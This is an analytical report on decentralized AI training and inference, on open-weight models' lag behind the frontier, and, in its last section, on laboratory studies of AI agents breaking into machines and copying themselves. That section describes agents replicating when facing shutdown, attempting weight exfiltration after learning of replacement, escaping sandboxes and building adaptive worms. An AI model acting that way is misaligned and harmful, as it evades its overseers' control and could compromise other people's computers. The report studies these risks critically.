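According to Cruz, sixteen rented A100 chips, enough to hold one copy of Orion-100B, cost about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a participant in Covenant-72B. The more expensive machines also did more work, so both runs performed about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, based on the reported speeds. Splitting the model made it cheaper to join, since a participant could contribute one chip for $1.25 an hour, but it did not make the computation cheaper.

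Some of the advocacy is careless with facts. In the opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026), Jake Brukhman writes that Pluralis trained its 8B model on "thousands" of GPUs and that every major objection has fallen. But Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor machines and a small group of Pluralis's own. Long thanks Brukhman for comments on Long's essay, so the two sources are connected.

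The developers also need a way to pay participants. Pluralis's network is designed so that no participant ever holds the whole model, which prevents people from taking it and no longer paying to use it. If this works, a model from such a network would be harder to copy than an ordinary open-weight model. A central service also checks every machine before it joins and can refuse to renew its access, so the operator keeps a good deal of control over a run that uses machines belonging to many owners.

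### When one company links its own data centres

Large AI companies may also want to train across several sites, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

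People sometimes also use the term "decentralized training" when one company trains a model across several of its own sites, but this has little in common with a network of volunteers. The company owns all the machines, so it doesn't have to worry about participants who leave or cheat. It chooses the same chips for each site and connects the sites with its own fibre-optic cables. The sites are few and enormous, so an outside observer could find them almost as easily as a single data centre.

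### Running one model on scattered machines

Running a model needs much less communication than training one, since there are no gradients to exchange. The usual approach is again to give each machine some of the layers. A trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes 500 GB, so 20 home computers with 32 GB cards could hold it, with 140 GB left for the key-value caches.

Each new token has to pass through all 20 machines in order before the next one can start. If each hop between machines takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes at least 0.6 seconds, even if the machines compute instantly. At that rate, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes ten minutes, and a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens takes more than three hours.

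More bandwidth would barely help, because most of the 30 milliseconds is latency. A 7.5B model's activations for a single token amount to about 130,000 bits, which a 100 Mbps link can send in little more than a millisecond.

Long prompts take longer to send between machines, because the machines process all of the prompt's tokens together. Snewin calculates that the activations for about 4,000 tokens take up 67 MB and need five seconds to send at 100 Mbps. Over 20 machines, these transfers take almost two minutes before the answer begins. The machines can shorten the wait by passing the prompt along in pieces, so that several links carry data at once.

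The network can produce far more tokens per second in total than any one user receives. Suppose each machine needs 5 milliseconds to run its layers for one token. A token then takes 0.7 seconds to go round the network, but each machine is busy for only 5 milliseconds, so the network could interleave 140 requests and produce 200 tokens a second in total. With a cache as compact as Kimi K2.6's, 140 requests of 8,000 tokens each would need about 39 GB, which fits easily in the spare memory. Batching several requests at each machine would raise the total further.

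The best-known system of this kind is Petals, a volunteer network that Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022. They reported running BLOOM, a model with 176B parameters, on consumer graphics cards at about one token per second. The project later advertised up to six tokens per second for Llama 2 70B, which is smaller and so needs fewer machines.

The number of hops matters more than the size of the model, so machines with a lot of memory have an advantage because fewer of them are needed. GLM-5.2, the 744B mixture-of-experts model discussed earlier, takes up about 372 GB at 4 bits and reads about 20 GB of weights for each token. According to Long, Apple's M3 Max chip supports up to 128 GB of memory and reads 400 GB per second. Four computers with that chip and 128 GB each could hold the model and read the weights for one token in 50 milliseconds. Four hops of 30 milliseconds each would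 add 120 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about six tokens per second. In one room, with hops of one millisecond, the same computers could reach about 18 tokens per second.

Speculative decoding also helps, because the network can check several guessed tokens in a single trip. Each correct guess saves more time when trips are slower.

Reliability is also a problem. If each of 20 machines is available 99% of the time, all 20 are up at once only 82% of the time. When one drops out, its part of the cache is lost, and another machine has to load the same layers and rebuild that part before the answer can continue. A dependable network therefore needs several machines for each section of the model.

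For these reasons, scattered machines suit work in which nobody is waiting for a reply. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project split a model by layer over the internet to produce training data. Unattended agents are another possible use. METR's figures in an earlier section showed that GPT-5 typically used at least 100,000 tokens on a software task that took a person an hour. At 0.6 seconds a token, the 20-machine network would take about 17 hours to generate that many, but it could work on many such tasks at once.

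## Do falling costs spread capabilities or keep the leaders ahead?

As training gets cheaper, small groups can build models that only the richest companies could afford a few years earlier. The richest companies also get more for their money, so they can build even better models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023; published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025) sets out a simple model of how these two effects interact.

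### Two effects of the same improvement

In their model, a developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware prices determine how many operations that money buys, f_h(i), and the quality of the training methods determines how much performance the operations produce:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time. "Performance" means a direct measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts text. A capability is something the model can do, such as write working code, and it may appear suddenly when performance passes a threshold.

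Pilz and colleagues call the falling price of a given level of performance the access effect, because it lets more people reach that level. Training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall, or almost fourfold a year. The performance effect is the improvement that a fixed budget buys as prices fall. Someone with $1,000 in 2021 could have trained a better classifier, although 93% accuracy left little room to improve.

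They then imagine a company with a huge budget, a smaller company and an individual. The large company reaches a new capability first because its budget buys the highest performance available at the time. Further improvements bring the capability within reach of the smaller company and eventually the individual, but by then the large company has a much better model.

The largest developers will probably also be the first to reach most dangerous capabilities, so Pilz and colleagues want them to test their models thoroughly and tell governments what they find. Developers and governments could then build defences before others reach the same level. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the paper, Heim and Pilz call this interval the "critical period". Publishing an advanced model's weights ends it immediately, so the paper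 advises developers to share them only with responsible researchers.

Leading developers usually reach new capabilities first, but specialised models are an exception because they can take far less compute to train. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth as much as OpenAI's GPT-3. A small laboratory could therefore be the first to build a model with a dangerous biological ability.

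### How long a smaller budget delays a developer

Suppose the cost of a given performance falls tenfold a year, and a follower spends a hundredth as much as the leader. The leader reaches a new capability by spending $100 million, when the follower has $1 million. After one year the same capability costs $10 million and after two years it costs $1 million, so the follower arrives two years late. The general formula is

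delay in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

The table uses three of the rates from the earlier discussion of training efficiency, and leaves out the smaller effect of cheaper hardware.

| Yearly fall in cost | Follower spends a tenth | Follower spends a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 25 months | 50 months |
| 10x | 12 months | 24 months |
| 60x | 7 months | 13 months |

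Faster progress shortens the follower's delay but doesn't help it catch up with the leader. In the example, the leader can always spend 100 times as much as the follower on the methods available at the time. When the follower reaches the leader's old capability, the leader's $100 million buys performance that would have cost $10 billion two years earlier.

Budgets also change. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020 and GPT-4 up to $100 million in 2023, a nearly threefold increase each year. If the leader triples its spending every year and the follower's stays the same, the two-year delay grows by almost six months a year. If both triple their spending, the delay falls to about 16 months, because the follower's budget rises while the price falls.

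### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag of open-weight models is easier to measure than a company's budget, because their release dates and test scores are public. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index (ECI) to find an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and reported an average of four months for January to May 2026.

To get these figures, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method favors open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of resamplings of the test scores. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag for 2026 is six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions and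 closed developers don't always release their best models.

The lag varies between tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures how far two Chinese open-weight models lag behind closed models at breaking into computer systems. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

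AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its internal tests of models from 2025. But seven months isn't a firm upper limit, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for this kind of work.

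On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Some forecasters had expected the lag to disappear. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the result at face value, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months.

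A three-month lag can still mean a large gap in ability if the leaders have just made rapid progress. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of that gap came from a change in the index that lowered the scores of Chinese models.

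### Why the lag is shorter than the budgets suggest

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). With costs falling tenfold a year, a developer that spends a tenth as much as the leader should trail it by a year. For falling costs alone to cut that delay to four months, they would have to fall 1,000-fold a year.

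Part of the explanation is that the developers of the best open models also invest heavily. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 12 times as much as the largest finished decentralized run. It guesses that GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error.

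Once a rich developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to pay to train it. Pilz and colleagues discuss this separately from their basic model, in which people can use only what they train themselves. The individual in their example gets the capability on the day of publication, if they can get the hardware to run it. Few individuals could run Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 44 RTX 5090 cards at 4 bits per parameter. Models that fit on a single card typically trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months.

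This route depends on someone funding a model and then giving it away. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, gives several reasons to do this. Nvidia hopes to sell more chips, Alibaba wants customers for its cloud service, and China supports several developers through a state fund of about $8 billion. But Meta has switched from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and developers in general now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights.

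Followers also copy methods. For example, Epoch AI notes that an academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own reasoning models within months, and some needed several times less computing power.

Copying has limits, though. Even if a follower fully understands the method, a new training run may take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially when the followers publish their work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use far more computing for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't give them everything they need.

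Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, favours followers more clearly. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model.

Distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5% on the science test GPQA-Diamond. The models distilled from it score 62.1% with 32B parameters, 49.1% with 7B and 33.8% with 1.5B. A student model probably also needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

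Epoch AI tentatively guesses that learning from stronger models can make up for a several-fold disadvantage in computing, but not a tenfold one. If it reduces the computing a follower needs by a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage becomes 2.5-fold, and the delay falls from a year to about five months. A five-month delay is close to the measured lags, although a factor of four is only one reading of "several".

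Leading developers and governments can make it harder for others to catch up. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026. It suggests that these measures could increase Chinese models' lag to nine months. Leading developers could also keep their strongest models private, but they would lose the income from selling access.

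### Ceilings, secrecy and loyal customers

Performance ceilings weaken the leaders' position. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now barely improves them. Other ceilings exist because the task requires only limited performance. A device that needs to understand twenty spoken commands works no better with a model that recognises rare words. Followers catch up in areas like these, even if the leaders remain far ahead in others.

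Secrecy lengthens the delay before others catch up with the leaders. In the basic model, everyone benefits equally from better methods, but Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies now keep many of theirs secret. A secret method that doubles the leader's efficiency has the same effect as doubling its budget. If costs fall tenfold a year, that adds nearly four months to the delay. Leaders can also run more copies of better models to do their research, which could widen the gap even if every company's share of the world's chips stayed the same.

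A company can keep its customers after it loses its technical lead. Pilz and colleagues point to Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software to make switching inconvenient. On OpenRouter, where switching models is easy, Chinese models' share of companies' token use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026, according to figures that RedMonk cites. Most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's other customers would leave as readily.

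The access effect matters most for tasks where better models soon stop helping, or where developers publish their weights and methods. The performance effect matters most where better models keep bringing new benefits and the leaders' budgets and secrets grow faster than everyone else's. This effect is especially strong in direct contests. A trading firm with a slightly faster or more accurate model can take most of the profit from an opportunity, even if its rivals' models have improved since last year.

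### When a lead protects anyone

A lead helps most when defenders use the better model against attackers who have a worse one. A software company could use a frontier model to find flaws in its programs, then fix them before weaker models can find them. This works only if defenders have access to the better model and install the fixes in time. Even if the models were equally good, a defender with more chips could run more copies and search more code.

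Access to the best models isn't guaranteed. According to @IT, when attackers broke into the AI company Hugging Face, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. Hugging Face then defended itself with an open-weight GLM model, which was less capable at this kind of work.

The leaders' advantage gives much less protection if a fixed level of ability is enough to cause serious harm. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good example. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In AISI's simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the leading models achieved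 it on about 20.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. This is plausible because the public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against such work and would give a student model few examples to learn from. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspects more generally that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to common tests in a way that somewhat weakened its wider abilities.

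Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so many real networks would be harder to attack. But an American model's ability to complete 28 steps instead of 17 does not protect a small company with poor security, which becomes safer only by improving its own defences.

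The price of using a model also matters once the model is good enough. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but the same money would pay for about 70 times as many runs.

The same reasoning applies to useful work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Someone who needs one of those tasks done benefits from these models even if a better one exists.

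Biology may be the hardest case for defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A lead of a few months is also short compared with the time needed to develop and distribute a medicine. But making a biological weapon requires laboratory work and materials as well as knowledge, so a model can pass the relevant threshold without giving most people the means to cause harm.

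The lead helps least if the danger is that nobody can control models above a certain level of capability. A responsible company that builds one might decide not to use it, but falling costs would let others build their own. If the leading companies paused there, open-weight developers might reach the same level in about four to seven months, judging by recent lags. They would probably take longer if they had relied on the leaders' newest models to train their own.

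## Can an AI model spread itself from machine to machine?

In laboratory tests, AI agents have got into other machines and set up working copies of a model there, and some of those copies have then done the same. The researchers told the agents to do this and used machines that were easy to get into. In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*).

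*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes two dangers. A person could deliberately release a self-copying agent, which requires only that the agent be capable of copying itself. An agent could also start copying itself on its own initiative, which requires both the capability and a propensity to do so without being told.

### The stages of self-replication

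To spread, an agent first has to find a machine it can contact. It then has to gain use of the machine, either through access someone has given it or by breaking in. Next it has to run a model there, which takes enough memory, a copy of the weights and software that suits the hardware. Finally, the new copy has to continue the process, so it needs the harness and the instructions as well as the weights.

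A self-replicating model spreads only if each copy produces, on average, more than one new working copy before someone shuts it down. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each copy gets 20 attempts, it produces two new copies on average, and the number of copies grows. With only five attempts, the average falls to half a copy, and the model eventually dies out. A low success rate therefore prevents spread only if something also limits the number of attempts.

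Early tests measured the necessary skills separately. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying weights out of a system, setting them up elsewhere and staying there for long periods. They concluded that the five frontier models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. Later experiments combine the stages.

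### Setting up a working copy

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first widely reported test of the whole copying process in December 2024. They told agents based on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to copy themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten. With so few trials, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 24% to 76% for Llama and 60% to 98% for Qwen.

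The same group then tested 32 models and found that 11 replicated themselves at least once in ten trials (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The agent already had access to the target machine but had to work out for itself how to move the files, install missing software, and start both the model and the harness. A trial counted as a success only if the new copy ran separately from the original and responded to requests.

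The smallest model that copied itself had 14B parameters and succeeded in 10% of its trials. A model with 123B parameters succeeded in 70%. Pan and colleagues mainly used open-weight models because an agent cannot copy a closed model's weights. An agent built on a closed model could copy its own harness, but the copy would still send every request to the developer's servers, and the developer could cut it off.

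This experiment tested installation more than escape. Pan and colleagues gave the models the instruction and the access, and the "machines" were containers (isolated software environments that behave like separate computers) on one physical server. The result still shows that open-weight models from 2024 could already do the installation. This is ordinary system administration, and developers are training models to do it better for commercial reasons.

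Machines outside a laboratory vary much more. Conventional malware usually works only on the kinds of system it was written for, whereas an agent can try to work out how to use an unfamiliar one. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the types included Apple computers, small Nvidia boards, an ordinary server processor and one of Google's AI chips.

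Copies can also pass on what they have learned without changing their weights. In another Anthropic test, each copy of the 9B model left notes for its successors. The success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI that might even work off an*. Even if the model rarely succeeds on the first machine of a new type, later copies may therefore do better.

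### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research required their agents to gain access themselves. One container held the agent and the model's weights, and another ran a web application with a weakness the researchers had planted. A single prompt told the agent to get into the second container and set up a complete copy of the model and harness there. The agent then worked without human help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

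Closed models could not copy themselves, so Claude and GPT agents copied the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table gives the success rates reported by Air and colleagues, which exclude runs where an agent refused to take part. The last column counts those refusals as failures.

| Agent's model | Model it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
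| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
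| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring capability. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, and those refusals would matter in practice because its developer controls access to it. Qwen3.5-122B refused even more often, but anyone who has its weights can retrain it not to refuse.

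Air and colleagues point out that the 27B model matched GPT-5.4 at 33%, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.4 used a different harness and had to copy a model more than four times as large. Each score also has a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 50%. The rise within the Claude family, from 6% to 81% in nine months, is better evidence of progress because the set-up stayed the same.

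The agents were better at breaking in than at copying. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it did not refuse, but only 19% ended with a working copy. The largest drop came when it handed the copying to a second agent, which found the model's files in only about 40% of the runs that reached that stage. Qwen3.5-35B took full control in 36% of its runs and never completed a copy. Its successor of the same size took control in 81% and completed a copy in 13%.

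Better coding agents make fewer mistakes like losing track of a file. Ordinary progress on office and programming tasks will therefore probably make models better at replicating too, even if no one is trying to improve that ability.

Companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards, but had removed it from that list by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

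### How realistic were the targets?

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told *The Guardian* that Palisade had tested its agents in environments "like soft jelly in many cases". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes him as expecting a much less frightening result on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. The description of the experiment supports him, since each target had one low-difficulty weakness, no layers of defence and nobody watching for intruders.

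O'Reilly also objected that the models are too big to move unnoticed. Sending 100 GB across a company's network after every break-in would attract attention, however fast the network is. Qwen3.5-122B is about that size, taking up 122 GB at 8 bits per parameter. But a 27B model at 4 bits per parameter takes up only 13.5 GB, about a ninth as much.

In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the published weights from the internet instead of copying them from the first machine, without anyone suggesting it. A monitored network would still record a transfer of many gigabytes. O'Reilly's point is therefore strong for companies that watch their networks, but much weaker for home computers and neglected servers, where nobody may be looking.

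Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) used a more varied target in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attack methods, so computer owners can stop them by repairing the flaws those methods rely on. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built a worm that used a language model to plan a new attack for each machine.

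The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. The network was made up of Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and it deliberately included weaknesses common on real corporate networks. In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network.

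The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated such models because the models reason well enough but lack specialised knowledge. Their harness supplied that knowledge when the model needed it and divided the work into smaller decisions. The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. If an attacker could do the same at scale, owners would have less time to patch their machines.

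That makes the study good evidence of what skilled people could build around a small model, but weaker evidence of what the model could do alone, since experts designed the harness. It also provides little evidence of how the worm would fare against defenders, because Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have hidden its activity and chose the weaknesses in advance. They withheld much of the harness for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment. The paper was still under peer review when they released it.

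### Does a copy make further copies?

Palisade tested this by saving the target's state after each successful attack and starting an attack on another target from there. The success rate for Qwen3.5-122B fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, although the targets had different weaknesses and may not have been equally hard. If each agent had only one try, all three attacks would succeed about one time in a thousand.

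In those runs, the researchers' software started each new round. Air and colleagues also tried a version in which the agents started the next round themselves. This version produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs with Qwen3.5-122B and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B.

In one experiment, the researchers used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model got into the second machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and the last copy was still able to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment.

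This was a single demonstration, so it can't establish a success rate for whole chains. The agents didn't have to search for targets or check whether a target could run the model, because each machine had the address of the next one and a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Outside a laboratory, most machines they found would be unsuitable.

The Toronto worm had more targets to choose from and a week to try them. Its longest chains reached seven generations, and the average across the 15 runs was 5.1. It grew from one copy to about 21 in a week, doubling about every day and a half on average, though it may have spread faster at first, before it began to run out of machines.

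### Finding hardware that can run the model

Guan and colleagues got around the shortage of suitable machines by having the worm install different software depending on the hardware. On captured machines with a GPU, it started a full copy of the model. On weaker devices, it installed only the agent program, which sent queries to a model on one of the captured GPU machines. This let the worm spread to devices that could never run a language model, but the agent program on such a device could no longer plan if it lost contact with every copy of the model.

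Zhou and Freeman looked at whether cheap devices could run a model without data-centre hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic split Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model from Google, across 15 unbranded Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. At 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights would take up 13 GB, or just under 0.9 GB per box. Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second.

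At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes. METR measured at least 100,000 tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. If setting up another copy took that many, the boxes would need three days just to write them. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect such a replicator to be slow, "with a doubling time of days". A slow replicator could still spread if nobody removed it, but a box's owner or internet provider would have days to notice each step.

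The TV boxes only ran a model. Anthropic tested spread separately, on eight virtual Android devices in a data centre. The agent had to move from device to device through a connection the researchers had left open without a password, transfer the files, and start a model on each device. GLM-5.2, a 744B open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that the researchers removed some security steps from these tests.

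However, GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and weaker model, on each device rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the virtual devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. Tom's Hardware reports that no other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The smaller models had a way to ask a larger one for help but did not use it effectively.

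Tom's Hardware concludes that models able to manage the spread are too big for cheap devices, while the models that fit are too unreliable. A criminal could run the large model on a rented server and use it to direct the other machines, but investigators could then stop the spread by finding the server, as they could with ordinary malware controlled from a central machine.

### Would a model copy itself without being told to?

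Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave agents two jobs in which copying themselves was one possible solution, but didn't tell them to do so. Each agent ran as a service on a managed cluster, a group of machines whose software can start and stop copies of a program. In one job, the agent had to keep the service working properly as requests increased. In the other, it had to keep the service available while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. The researchers tested 21 models, with ten trials of each job.

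In the busy-service job, Qwen2.5 72B made 66 copies in total and exceeded the number it needed in every trial. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 and never exceeded the number it needed. When an automatic process was shutting copies down, however, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in nine trials out of ten, and Qwen2.5 72B in none. A model that is restrained in one situation may not be in another, so a single test cannot show that a model is safe.

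Zhang and colleagues say that more than half the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". That is a strong description, because the agents had permission to manage the cluster, where starting extra copies is the normal way to handle heavy demand. All the copies stayed inside the cluster. For closed models, the copies contained only the agent program, because the model itself ran on its developer's servers.

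In the second job, some agents came closest to escaping by setting up a separate service that the shutdown process did not affect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in four. But the instructions told them to keep the service running without interruption, and the researchers counted setting up the separate service as completing the task. The agents may just have been following instructions, with too little regard for why someone might want the service to stop.

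Zhang and colleagues also repeated the busy-service job with an instruction not to use any of the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then made copies in two trials instead of nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies, but Qwen3-32B still made them in nine trials. According to the paper's text, the Claude models all stopped, but its table shows Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in all ten trials.

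When the instructions added that a failed agent would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini made copies in three trials instead of two. That difference is too small to support Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that a threat to an agent's survival can override a restriction.

They also reported that letting a model reason before acting made it more restrained. In the busy-service job, Qwen3-32B made excess copies in 80% of trials with reasoning and 100% without. In the shutdown job, however, excess copying rose from 40% of trials without reasoning to 70% with it. They base their claim about that job on a combined risk score, which fell from 0.85 to 0.70 with reasoning. The 0.85 seems to be a mistake, because their formula cannot give more than 0.70 when 40% of trials have excess copies.

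Other tests come closer to the behaviour people worry about. Pan and colleagues report cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task came across evidence that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and others in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers would replace them. In both cases the researchers built the situation to see whether this would happen, so we cannot infer from the results how often it would happen in ordinary use.

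Agents have also escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments used for testing, without copying themselves. Air and colleagues describe an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos found real weaknesses and got out of its sandbox but did not transfer its weights. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, according to Digital Trends, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and left notes for one another. These cases make it harder to assume that agents will stay within the machines chosen for them, but they don't show a general drive to replicate.

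A low propensity to spread would also give little protection against deliberate misuse. The Toronto worm didn't need a model inclined to spread, because its designers had built spreading into the harness.

### Anthropic's forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30B parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If these models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's performance on the simplified tests by the end of 2026. Self-copying systems based on small models might be possible "soon after". NDTV calls the 2026 date a rough projection.

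The forecast of less than three months seems very short for a 25-fold reduction in size, from 744B parameters to 30B. At the pace of the densing law, the fastest of the rates discussed earlier, that reduction would take about 16 months, so a 30B model would match GLM-5.2's general ability in late 2027 at the earliest.

But small models may match large models at one kind of task much sooner than at everything. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 roughly equalled Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. If models that fit on a gaming graphics card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months, a small model would reach that level between May and November 2026, or somewhat later if the lag is longer for agents.

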